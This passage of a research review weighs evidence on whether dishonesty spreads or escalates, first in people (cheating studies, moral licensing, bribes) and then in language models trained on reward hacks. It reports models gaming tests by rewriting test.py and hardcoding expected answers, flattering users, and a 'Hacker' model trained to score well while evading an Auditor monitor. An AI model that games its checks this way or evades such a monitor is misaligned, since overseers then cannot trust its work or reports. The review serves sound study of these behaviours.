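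In a second experiment, all the training tasks were unmonitored, so the model saw no examples of hacks that had to escape detection. Its hacking on monitored serious-harm tasks still rose, from 23% to 50%, which is harder to explain as copying from the training examples. Hacking by the smaller GPT-4.1-mini rose less than GPT-4.1's after the mixed training and did not change significantly after the unmonitored training. Larger models may generalize more, but two models are weak evidence for this.

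Faulty tasks and chance in the choice of test tasks can't account for increases this large. But Dunn and colleagues did only one training run for each result, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

A more serious weakness is that the control was the untrained model. A better control would have been a copy trained on the same kind of tasks with the loopholes closed. The count includes only successful hacks, so an attempt that fails because the model picks the wrong commands isn't counted. About 750 worked examples could have taught GPT-4.1 how to solve tasks of this kind, so some of the increase may reflect skill rather than willingness.

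Dunn and colleagues think general bad character is unlikely to be the full explanation of what the models learned, because the trained models did not appear to misbehave on the non-hackable tasks, where hacking could not increase their reward. This evidence is weakened by the fact that about a third of those tasks failed the contractors' check.

### Severity without steps

This is escalation in the sense that training on minor violations made serious ones more likely. But it does not show that each violation makes a slightly worse one easier. All the training tasks were minor and all the test tasks were serious, and the experiment did not compare gradual with sudden exposure to serious temptations. GPT-4.1 may have learned to choose whichever commands score highest, regardless of harm, which could produce the same result without any gradual escalation.

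This simpler explanation is more likely because all the tasks came from the same process and have the same structure, so a minor task and a serious one may differ less for the model than two real jobs would. The prompts also draw attention to the reward and to the tools for gaming it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the model might be playing the role of a reward-maximising agent. A model playing that role might treat the mention of those tools as a cue to use them.

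A slope also requires the model to resist serious acts more than minor ones at the start, which it may not do if it treats the harm as imaginary. Dunn and colleagues read 25 samples of GPT-4.1's written reasoning from before the finetuning, and in eight of them the model described the task as a simulation or a test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often reasoned that simulated harm doesn't matter. The harm scale measures how bad the acts would be in reality, but the model may not represent them that way.

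Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 learned by copying hacks that another model had written, rather than by being rewarded for hacks it tried itself. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning to train two other models on coding tasks with loopholes. Both models then hacked more in unfamiliar environments, but unevenly, and they often stopped after the first exploit they found. The researchers did not grade the tasks by harm, so the experiment doesn't test escalation, but it gives some reason to doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce an increase of 50 percentage points.

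### Earlier turns in the same conversation

Training changes a model's weights, and the change carries over into every later conversation. Within a conversation the weights stay fixed, and earlier turns affect later ones only because the model rereads them as part of its input, so this effect ends with the conversation. Dunn and colleagues measured the effect of training, because each test task was a separate prompt that contained no earlier hack. Experiments on people can't separate the two effects as cleanly, because a participant in the penny-jar task remembers the previous 30 jars.

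Repeated hacking within a conversation is easy to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while remembering the earlier games and with access to a hidden file containing the answer. The models often needed several games to discover the file, but once they had used it they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a model that has found the answer once probably also knows where to look next time. The runs with a first hack may also have been more prone to hacking than the others from the start.

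*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided the selection problem by controlling what each model saw first. The models worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and they had instructions not to cheat the tests. On the first problem, some models saw a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, while others saw an empty record. All of them then got a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the models that had seen the cheat also cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

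Vaid then gave the second problem to a fresh copy of the model that had only the first copy's written notes. The difference shrank to 39% versus 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. But having cheated doesn't fully explain the effect, because models that saw a teammate's cheat had a method to copy as well as a history of cheating. The second cheat was also no more serious than the first, so this is transfer within a conversation rather than escalation.

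A model's own earlier answer can influence it even when nothing dishonest is involved. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He fixed the first answer as Yes or No and measured how this changed the second. If ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers Yes to the second question, the effect, which he calls coupling, is

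κ = ℓ(after Yes) − ℓ(after No).

If a model answered Yes to the second question 60% of the time after a Yes and 40% after a No (made-up numbers), κ would be about 0.8. Armstrong traced most of the effect in every model to a single direction in its internal activity. An earlier hack could therefore lead to a later one partly because models ordinarily tend to build on their previous answers. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can become more likely to break a rule even after handling a similar case correctly.

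A first violation can also predict later ones without violations becoming more frequent. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, followed conversations in which the model's first reply had broken a design requirement. The model broke the same requirement in 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of cases over the next three turns.

The closest match to gradual escalation comes from sequences of requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews a foot-in-the-door experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Putting a smaller, already granted request before an objectionable one raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%, a much larger effect than is usual in people. But the user chooses the larger act, so the result shows that a model becomes easier to lead, not that it moves towards more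 serious acts by itself.

Jordan's own experiment reversed the order by giving nine models a large request designed to be refused, then a smaller version of it. The requests were for critical verdicts on types of institution. Anthropic's Opus 5 granted the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after the large one. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Since models can respond to the same sequence in opposite ways, it is risky to assume that a pattern found in people applies to models in general.

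Effects within a conversation could become permanent if developers train on the conversation. Suppose a model attempts several tasks in one session, and an early hack makes later hacks more likely. If all the hacks score well, reinforcement learning strengthens them. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set this way would cause lasting misalignment.

### The missing experiment

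To find out whether starting with minor reward hacks leads models to serious ones, researchers would have to vary the order of severity and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which success at easier forms of gaming made later exploitation of the evaluator more likely. But researchers can't say that the order mattered without comparing rising severity with other orders.

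Dunn and colleagues' tasks would be a good starting point, although the harm levels would need more checking. Researchers could take 150 hacks from each of the four lower levels and keep the highest level for testing. They would train three copies of one model on these 600 examples, one in rising order of severity, one in random order and one in falling order. A fourth copy would train on versions of the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Each test task would start a new conversation to exclude the effects of earlier turns.

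If small steps make larger ones easier, as Welsh and colleagues found with people, the copy trained in rising order should hack most on the held-out level. If an early serious hack weakens the model's restraint most, the copy trained in falling order should hack most. If hacking generalizes across severity levels, all three orders should produce about the same rate. With 300 hackable test tasks per copy, chance in the test sample alone could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points. Training adds more variation, so researchers would need several runs of each order.

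The main difficulty is that the three copies would finish on different material. The rising order ends with the hacks most like the test, and the falling order ends with the mildest. The final examples can strongly affect the result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by earlier training on insecure code. But misalignment that seems suppressed may remain. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour looked almost normal in standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers to two of eight questions when the prompt resembled the earlier training.

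Researchers could reduce this problem by giving every copy the same final block of mixed hacks, and by testing throughout training as well as at the end. Every copy must also get the same total amount of training, because a copy that trained for longer could look worse for reasons unrelated to order. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models at successive points in training and found that broad misalignment appears late, after a model has mastered the task it is training on. Order can affect when hacking begins, but *SimHack* (2026) varied how easy tasks were to hack or solve, not how serious the hacks were.

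Reinforcement learning would make the experiment more realistic but harder to control. Researchers can't decide in advance how many hacks the model will be rewarded for, because it is rewarded only for hacks it tries. A copy that starts with the most serious tasks might never hack them, and so learn nothing from them. Ending each stage after a fixed number of rewarded hacks would equalise the rewards, but the copies would then differ in how many attempts they had made. Researchers could run both versions, using imitation to test whether order changes what a model does after learning from the same examples, and reinforcement learning to test whether minor hacks help it discover serious ones.

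## Transfer between settings in people

In the penny-jar experiment, each person lied repeatedly about the same thing. Transfer concerns whether a pupil who cheats in a spelling test also cheats at games, and whether the first act led to the second. Psychologists have nearly a century of evidence about whether cheating in one setting goes with cheating in another, but much less about whether one causes the other.

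### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s, American educators disagreed about whether schools could teach honesty as a general trait. If they could, a child who learned to be honest in class would also be honest at home and at play. Mark May doubted it, arguing that "habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common." He and Hugh Hartshorne studied the question in the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project. Fairchild's (2006) dissertation describes their methods. Their first volume, published in 1928, covered deceit in 10,865 pupils from 23 populations, including village schools, private schools and an orphanage. Each pupil spent about four hours on the tests.

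The tests gave children chances to cheat, steal and lie with no apparent risk. In one, the researchers collected a vocabulary test, secretly copied every paper, and returned the originals with an answer key for the children to mark themselves. They could then compare each paper with its copy to see which answers the child had changed. In another, children had to do a puzzle with their eyes shut. On one version, the odds of succeeding three times in a row without peeping were 1 in 4,096. To test stealing, the researchers gave each child a numbered box of puzzles with a dime in it, and checked whether the dime was still there when the box came back. To test lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated. Twenty-two of the opportunities to cheat were in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework.

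Hartshorne and May then calculated the correlations between children's behaviour on different tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests ranked the children identically, and 0 that behaviour on one didn't help predict behaviour on the other. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, the correlations ranged from −0.003 to 0.312. The average was about 0.2. If half of the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of the others.

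Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general trait of honesty. Under their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends mainly on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child understands what the act implies.

### What happens when the tests are combined

A single test is a poor measure of a child. Someone who usually cheats may already know the answers that day, and someone who usually doesn't may be desperate for a good mark. Adding up several tests averages out some of these accidents. If every test correlates with every other at *r*, the total from *k* tests should correlate with the total from *k* other tests at

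*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2 and five tests in each set, this comes to 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. So the correlation between totals can be fairly strong even when these correlations between single tests are weak.

Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, a defence of the idea of character, reports correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 when Hartshorne and May's measures are combined. His main example, a correlation of 0.61, is between children's total score on tests of helpfulness and their reputation for it, so it is only indirectly relevant to cheating. But the point about combining measures also applies to the tests of deceit. Roger Burton reanalysed those tests in 1963 and concluded that children have some general tendency to be honest when tempted, although he agreed with Hartshorne and May that people don't divide into the honest and the dishonest.

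Krahe describes a different objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport. A child might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, having plenty of pocket money. The researchers put both acts in one category, but the child may not see them as similar and could be behaving quite predictably. Children may also be less consistent than adults, as Croom argues, so the 1920s figures may understate adults' consistency.

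These results led to a long dispute about whether personality or circumstances determine behaviour. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, a later article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that both sides were right. A person's behaviour at a given moment varies a lot with the situation, but their average behaviour over a long period is very stable. One known lie is therefore weak evidence about what someone will do in a different setting, while a long record across many settings is much better evidence.

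### Laboratory tasks, crime and personality

Modern experiments also find modest links between tasks. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people placed 30 balls under a rule that they could earn more by breaking. About a week later, they reported private die rolls for money. The more often people had followed the rule, the lower the rolls they tended to report, with a correlation of −0.29. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.5. Because breaking the ball rule didn't deceive anyone, the result links dishonesty with a wider willingness to break rules.

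Such correlations are weak partly because of the tasks. *How often do you cheat?* argues that anonymous coin and die tasks make it impossible to link dishonesty to personality traits. This is too strong, since researchers can still compare the reports of people who score high and low on a trait. But luck does hide much of the link. Suppose a coin task pays for heads, and 40% of people always report heads while the other 60% always tell the truth. If everyone does the task twice, the same people cheat both times, but the correlation between the two reports is only about 0.29, because half of the honest people throw heads by chance each time.

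Evidence on whether cheating in the laboratory predicts misconduct outside it is mixed. *What Deters Crime?* compared people's results on a die task with their own estimates of how likely they were to commit seven illegal acts. Across five countries the correlation was 0.08, which was statistically significant but too small to predict much. It was 0.20 in Germany and 0.26 in the United States, mostly because of the students in those samples, and not significant in China, Colombia or Portugal. People who cheat for money may also understate how likely they are to break the law, which would make the link look weaker. In *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, Cohn and Maréchal (2018) used actual behaviour instead, and found that pupils who cheated in an experimental task were more likely to disrupt lessons, miss school and leave homework undone.

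Personality questionnaires provide similar evidence. Honesty-humility is one of six broad traits in a model of personality. People with low scores are more willing to manipulate others and bend rules for gain, and tend to feel entitled to special treatment. In *Who Lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies with 5,002 participants and found that people who scored higher on honesty-humility cheated less. The other basic traits they examined didn't improve the prediction once they accounted for honesty-humility.

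### Why a correlation does not show spread

The selection problem applies to all these results. Someone low in honesty-humility will tend to cheat at dice and miss school, even if neither act causes the other. The ball-and-dice experiment can't distinguish a stable trait from spread between the tasks, because everyone did both tasks in the same order.

Stability over time is just as ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* distinguishes it from consistency across situations. A temperate person shows stability by repeatedly eating moderately at restaurants, and consistency by also being moderate when eating alone or drinking. Krahe reports that people's ratings on many traits correlate at 0.7 or more over periods of up to thirty years. If anything, this makes links between settings easier to explain without spread, since a trait that lasts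 for decades can affect behaviour in all of them.

Hartshorne and May reported that children's consistency did not increase much between the fifth and eighth grades, which hints that dishonesty does not spread gradually between settings. If cheating in class tended to lead to cheating at games and at home, older children should have been more consistent, because the habit would have had longer to spread. The comparison is rough, since children of different ages also differ in other ways.

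### Moral licensing and compensation

Some psychologists have predicted the reverse of spread. According to the theory of moral licensing, a good deed makes a later bad one more likely, because people who have just behaved well can misbehave and still think of themselves as good. In one experiment, people who had written about themselves using words such as "kind" and "generous" then gave less to charity. In moral compensation, the counterpart of licensing, people who have behaved badly try to make up for it. For example, an employee who has hidden a product's defects from customers might start suggesting ways to improve the product.

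If people keep a moral account in which good acts make up for bad ones, cheating in one setting should make them more honest in the next. Consistency theory predicts that they will cheat again, because they have come to see cheating as something they do or have found a way to justify it. Some people may respond one way and some the other, so the two effects could cancel out on average.

Zou, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, pooled 34 studies of employees who had done something unethical for their employer's benefit. They report that guilt and shame can lead employees to make amends, but that negative emotions can also lead to further misconduct. Pride can likewise lead to more misconduct or to greater effort for the employer. The theory therefore isn't much help in predicting what a particular employee will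 do next. Most of the studies were surveys that measured everything at once or relied on memory, so they can't establish that the first act led to the later behaviour.

The evidence for licensing has weakened as well. Two meta-analyses found an effect, but several attempts to replicate it failed. A later analysis by Kuper and Bott suggested that journals had mostly published positive results and that the true effect could be close to zero.

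### A test with bribes

Bahník and Vranka (2022), in *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, tested moral licensing by controlling which temptations people faced first. Their 297 participants, mostly Czech students, sorted 200 coloured shapes moving across a computer screen. They were told to sort by colour and earned 3 points for every object. Some objects also carried a bribe of 30 to 180 points for sorting by shape instead. Each object sorted under the wrong colour took 200 points from a charity of the participant's choice. Taking a 120-point bribe therefore earned the participant 12 Czech crowns (about 50 US cents) and cost the charity 20 crowns.

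The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group got only low bribes, of 30 to 90 points, in the first 100 trials and only high ones, of 120 to 180 points, in the rest. The second group got the high bribes first, and the control group got bribes of all sizes throughout. If refusing a small bribe makes people feel freer to take a large one later, the gap between how often people took high and low bribes should have been unusually large in the first group.

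If anything, the gap was smaller in the group that started low. That group took high bribes about 2 percentage points more often than low ones, compared with about 7 points in the control group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is weak evidence that early refusals made people more honest. But the result nearly rules out licensing, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap 9.5 points smaller than the control group's to one just 0.5 points larger.

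The group that started with high bribes provides more direct evidence about spread. If taking large bribes had weakened people's restraint, this group should have gone on to take more of the small ones. Bahník and Vranka found no sign of this, though their estimate isn't precise enough to rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

Individuals behaved consistently, however. The share of bribes a person took in the first half of the task correlated with the share in the second half at 0.84 in the group that started low and 0.72 in the group that started high. These correlations are far higher than Hartshorne and May's, partly because each half contained many decisions instead of one and the task never changed. In the control group, participants were also about 8 percentage points more likely to take a bribe if they had taken the previous one. The statistical model allowed for lasting differences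 between people, so this could be a small effect of the earlier act, but it could also reflect passing moods or changes of strategy, because the earlier decision was not randomly assigned.

The experiment is a limited test of licensing, because turning down three crowns may not feel like much of a good deed and participants weren't told that the points stood for a bribe. It also can't show whether taking bribes makes people more likely to lie on a tax return, because both halves used the same task.

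### How much of this is causal

There is very little causal evidence that dishonesty in one setting leads to dishonesty in another. None of the studies above randomly varied who could cheat in one setting and then compared the groups in another. Hartshorne and May measured the same children in many settings but didn't vary what came first, while Bahník and Vranka did so only within one setting.

The weak correlations among schoolchildren suggest a limit on how much dishonesty could spread between settings over a short period. When 60% of those who cheat on one test cheat on another, compared with 40% of the rest, spread can account for at most the 20-point gap, unless something else was counteracting it. Lasting differences between the children presumably explain part of the gap, and may explain all of it. Four hours of testing would not necessarily reveal spread that takes years, as in a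 career of fraud.

One dishonest act can also lead to another without changing the person. When Hartshorne and May asked children whether they had cheated, only those who had cheated had a reason to lie about it. A child who lied to cover up the cheating might have been just as willing to lie before it.

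## Transfer between tasks in models

Since 2024, researchers have rewarded language models for cheating on some tasks and then tested them on different ones, an experiment that has not been done with people.

The first such experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model by today's standards. The researchers built eight sets of easy multiple-choice tasks in which a dishonest or unhelpful answer scored best. They trained the model on four sets that rewarded mild hacks already seen in real chatbots, such as agreeing with the opinion a user had just expressed. They kept the other four sets, which allowed more serious hacks, for testing. In one, the model chose between pieces of code, and in another it worked as an email assistant.

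Training used expert iteration over 15 rounds, each with 400 questions and five attempts per question. The model reasoned in a private scratchpad before it answered, and nobody showed it how to hack. After training, it hacked the held-out tasks 2.6 times as often as before, although the increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email tasks to 19 on the code tasks.

After training, the model also reasoned more often about what its user or grader believed and how its answer would be evaluated, according to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of scratchpad samples from before and after training. The scoring during training ignored the scratchpad, so such reasoning presumably became more common because it tended to lead to high-scoring answers.

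The figure of 2.6 compares the trained model with the same model before training. In a companion experiment with a better control, researchers finetuned some copies of GPT-3.5 on examples of hacking and others on honest, helpful answers. The hacking examples led to 1.3 to 2 times as much hacking on other tasks as the best comparison did. But in most versions of the experiment, the honest examples also increased hacking. The researchers suggested that finetuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safeguards, and that practice may have helped the model understand the questions. Some of the increase in the main experiment may therefore not have come from learning to cheat.

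The conditions also favored transfer. At least half of the training questions in these experiments could be hacked, far more than in normal training, and the hacks were simple enough for a model to find by chance.

### A small dose of cheating

Khalifa and colleagues started with much less hacking in their training data. To prepare models for the arithmetic puzzles in Countdown-Code, they collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed test.py. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the test. About 1.2% of the answers they kept (fewer than 200) were hacks of this kind.

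Khalifa and colleagues worked with eight small open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzles. When the researchers first finetuned models on o4-mini's answers, the models still hardly ever hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but several began exploiting the loophole within 100 training steps. In the final tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time.

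Such a small number of examples probably mattered because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. A model that has seen no examples of rewriting test.py may not try it, but one that has seen a few will occasionally try it on a puzzle it can't solve.

Some models resisted, with hacking rates that stayed near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B's resistance depended on the dose of hacks. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, it ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every dose, and reached that rate sooner at larger doses. For Qwen2.5-3B, the dose also affected the final rate, which levelled off at about 19% with the smallest dose and around half with the larger ones. Khalifa and colleagues ran this experiment on only three small models, so it is unclear whether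 a larger dose would have overcome Llama-3.1-8B's resistance.

### From puzzles to ordinary programming

They then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem. GPT-5 nano judged whether each solution had copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values instead of solving the problem. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

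The hacking rate is the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 0.04 before any training to 0.41 after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 0.03 to 0.38. Qwen3-8B was still at 0.03 after imitating o4-mini's answers and reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the change in this model. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of programming problems, the three models ended with hacking rates between 0.10 and 0.14.

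The technique changed with the task. On the puzzles, models that had imitated o4-mini learned to disable the test. On HumanEval, they wrote the expected answers into their solutions. One problem asked for the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct returned 1 for every number. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models generalise a disposition to exploit proxy rewards rather than any particular technique.

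That reading is reasonable, but the two settings are similar. Both prompts present a solution.py and a test.py, ask for edited versions of both, and tell the model that its reward depends on passing the test. In its solution to the divisor problem, the model left a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass, and it had used the same verb when it disabled tests in the puzzles. One example is weak evidence, but a stock phrase or a familiar file layout could explain some of the transfer.

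The experiment also lacks the ideal control, a copy of the model trained on the same puzzles with test.py locked and then tested on HumanEval. The closest substitute is a version of the training that penalised hacking on the puzzles. It cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval from 0.38 to as little as 0.15, which is good evidence that rewarded hacking, rather than puzzle practice in general, caused much of the increase.

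### From code to flattery

Programming problems resemble one another, so transfer between quite different activities would be better evidence of a general habit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for transfer in both directions between code gaming and sycophancy. Code gaming covers writing test answers into a program and tampering with the tests, while sycophancy here means that a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

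Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy earned no reward. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates match those for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. When Beigi and colleagues trained that model on the sycophancy task with ordinary reinforcement learning, its sycophancy rate reached 71.8%, so training on code alone produced well over half the increase that direct training did.

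However, these models were deliberately trained to hack. Beigi and colleagues were building a defence against reward hacking, so they trained a model called the Hacker to find flaws in a fixed reward model. The Hacker lost reward whenever a second program, the Auditor, flagged a suspected exploit. It therefore practised scoring well on the reward model while evading the Auditor, which is closer to rehearsing deception than to ordinary training with a faulty test. A model that merely came across a loophole might show less transfer. Both increases are also measured against the model before this training, so a general weakening of its earlier good behaviour could account for part of them.

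The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and tries to tell exploits from good answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained on sycophancy or on excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other. Between code gaming and either of these, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Yet training on code gaming spread most to other behaviour. If the Hacker learned something common to code and flattery, it was not something that made the resulting answers produce similar activity in the reward model. It may have been a way of choosing answers, which an Auditor that reads only the reward model's activity could easily miss.

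### Able to hack but not inclined to

A model can learn how to find loopholes without becoming more inclined to use them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes experiments that separate these two effects. The group wrote roughly 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as inserting a particular comment, and others were hard for the best open models of the time. Each type had its own flawed checking program, and each problem contained a hint, disguised as a log or a specification, from which a model could work out the flaw.

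EleutherAI finetuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

Qwen models were also hard to train to hack with reinforcement learning. In the many versions of the training that EleutherAI tried, the 8B and 14B models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for hacks. This fits the Countdown-Code results, where hacking carried over to HumanEval less in Qwen3-8B than in either of the older Qwen models.

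But it isn't a fixed trait of Qwen 3. EleutherAI later finetuned Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking. According to its model card, the resulting model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, exploited the checkers in 2.1% of attempts when asked to hack, compared with 0.9% for the original. It favoured the same three types of exploit as the original, in the same order, even though the documents described others. Reinforcement learning then led to almost total exploitation within tens of steps on problem sets where those three types were common, but not where they were rare. The model seems to have needed frequent chances to use exploits it already knew.

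Exploits spread further in a follow-up experiment with GPT-OSS 20B. EleutherAI finetuned the model on 14 types of exploit and tested it on ten others, and it learned to use all ten. Its overall exploit rate on those ten rose from about 0.03% near the start of training to 61%. Two control copies trained on other material never passed 10% on any type. This shows that training alone was not enough to produce the increase, but it doesn't show that training on cheating was necessary, because the control material looked quite different from the coding problems. At one point the write-up also lists the test problems as training data. This is probably a mistake, since it states elsewhere that the two sets of exploits did not overlap, but if it were true, the result would not be transfer.

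### How reward could spread a habit

Reinforcement learning gives a score to a whole attempt, not to the step that earned it. A language model writes an attempt *y* in response to a prompt *x* one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of the attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

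Training pushes the log-probability of every token in an attempt up or down using the same multiplier, which is the attempt's score minus its group's average. If a model writes in its reasoning that only the test matters, then rewrites the test and scores above its group's average, both the reasoning and the rewriting become more likely.

Features that appear in good and bad attempts alike gain little. With two passes in a group of eight, as in the earlier example, A is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. Suppose both passes are hacks, and that they and three of the failures contain a remark about the test. As a rough measure, the net push towards such remarks is

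2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75.

If all eight attempts contained the remark, the net push on it would be 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. Reward therefore strengthens what the successful attempts share and the failures lack. Imitation has no failures to subtract, so it strengthens everything in the examples, including what didn't help.

Over thousands of training tasks, the details of each task shift the model's weights in different directions, while anything the rewarded attempts have in common shifts them in the same direction each time. The model uses many of the same weights on other tasks, so this shared change can affect its behavior there too.

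However, it is often unclear what the rewarded attempts have in common. OpenAI cites a game-playing program that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both habits would have earned the same reward during training. Similarly, a model that hacks a task by rewriting test.py produces a particular piece of code, exploits a loophole, and may also be thinking about how the grader works. Training can strengthen any of these, or several at once, and the score does not determine which.

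### Particular code, loopholes or the grader

Some of what the models learned was tied to particular code, but this can't explain all of the spread between tasks. On the Countdown puzzles, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacks rewrote test.py, as o4-mini's had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its hack through reinforcement learning without examples, never edited that file and changed the target number every time. The three exploits that EleutherAI's altered Qwen3-8B used most also suggest narrow learning. If reward strengthened only particular code, hacking would spread only to places where that code works. That wouldn't explain why the Countdown models switched to hardcoding expected answers on HumanEval, let alone why code gaming increased flattery.

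GPT-OSS used exploit types it had never practised, which is consistent with a general search for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides evidence from outside programming. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to find loopholes in systems of rules. Models trained only on historical regulations went on to find loopholes in fictional and synthetic ones. In the best case, they beat models trained directly on those rules by more than 15 percentage points, perhaps because real regulations have several loopholes that interact. The experiment shows that the skill transfers. Because finding loopholes was the assigned task, it doesn't show that a model will use the skill when nobody wants it to, and Qwen 3 32B, which had the skill, mostly didn't use it.

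The third candidate is thinking about the grader, and the most direct evidence for it comes from an experiment that trained on no hacks. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one incorrect test. It was prompted to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution, which it did 28% of the time. The researchers discarded every hack, removed the prompt, and finetuned the model on the remaining 146 honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them. The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind.

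Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The model apparently learned to dwell on the tests, and this outweighed the honest endings. The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. Models that already think about the tests may have learned mainly from the honest endings. The researchers did not train a copy on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest check. Because the model was trained by imitation, the talk of tests could be strengthened without being rewarded.

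OpenAI also found that during some large-scale reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. This habit could connect cheating on code with flattery, because a model that reasons about what an evaluator wants can use that reasoning to game a coding test or to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The changes in GPT-3.5's scratchpads are consistent with this explanation. But a model can reason about its grader without cheating, as careful students do before exams.

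Explicit reasoning of this kind isn't always necessary for hacking to spread. Copies of GPT-3.5 trained on answers without a scratchpad hacked other tasks 25% of the time, compared with 35% for copies trained on reasoning as well. In its follow-up on GPT-OSS, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint and in 16.7% of 192 exploits later in training. The early exploits looked accidental and the later ones deliberate, so in this model the habit of producing exploitable code seems to have come before the talk about it.

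### When a change in skill looks like transfer

A rise in successful hacks can reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to cheat, and this may partly explain the rise in Dunn and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model tries to cheat on 40 of 100 held-out tasks but succeeds on only 10 because its code often crashes. If training on unrelated programming tasks improves its code so that it succeeds on 30, the measured hacking rate triples even though the model still tries to cheat on 40. EleutherAI found that finetuning mostly improved this kind of skill, making models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

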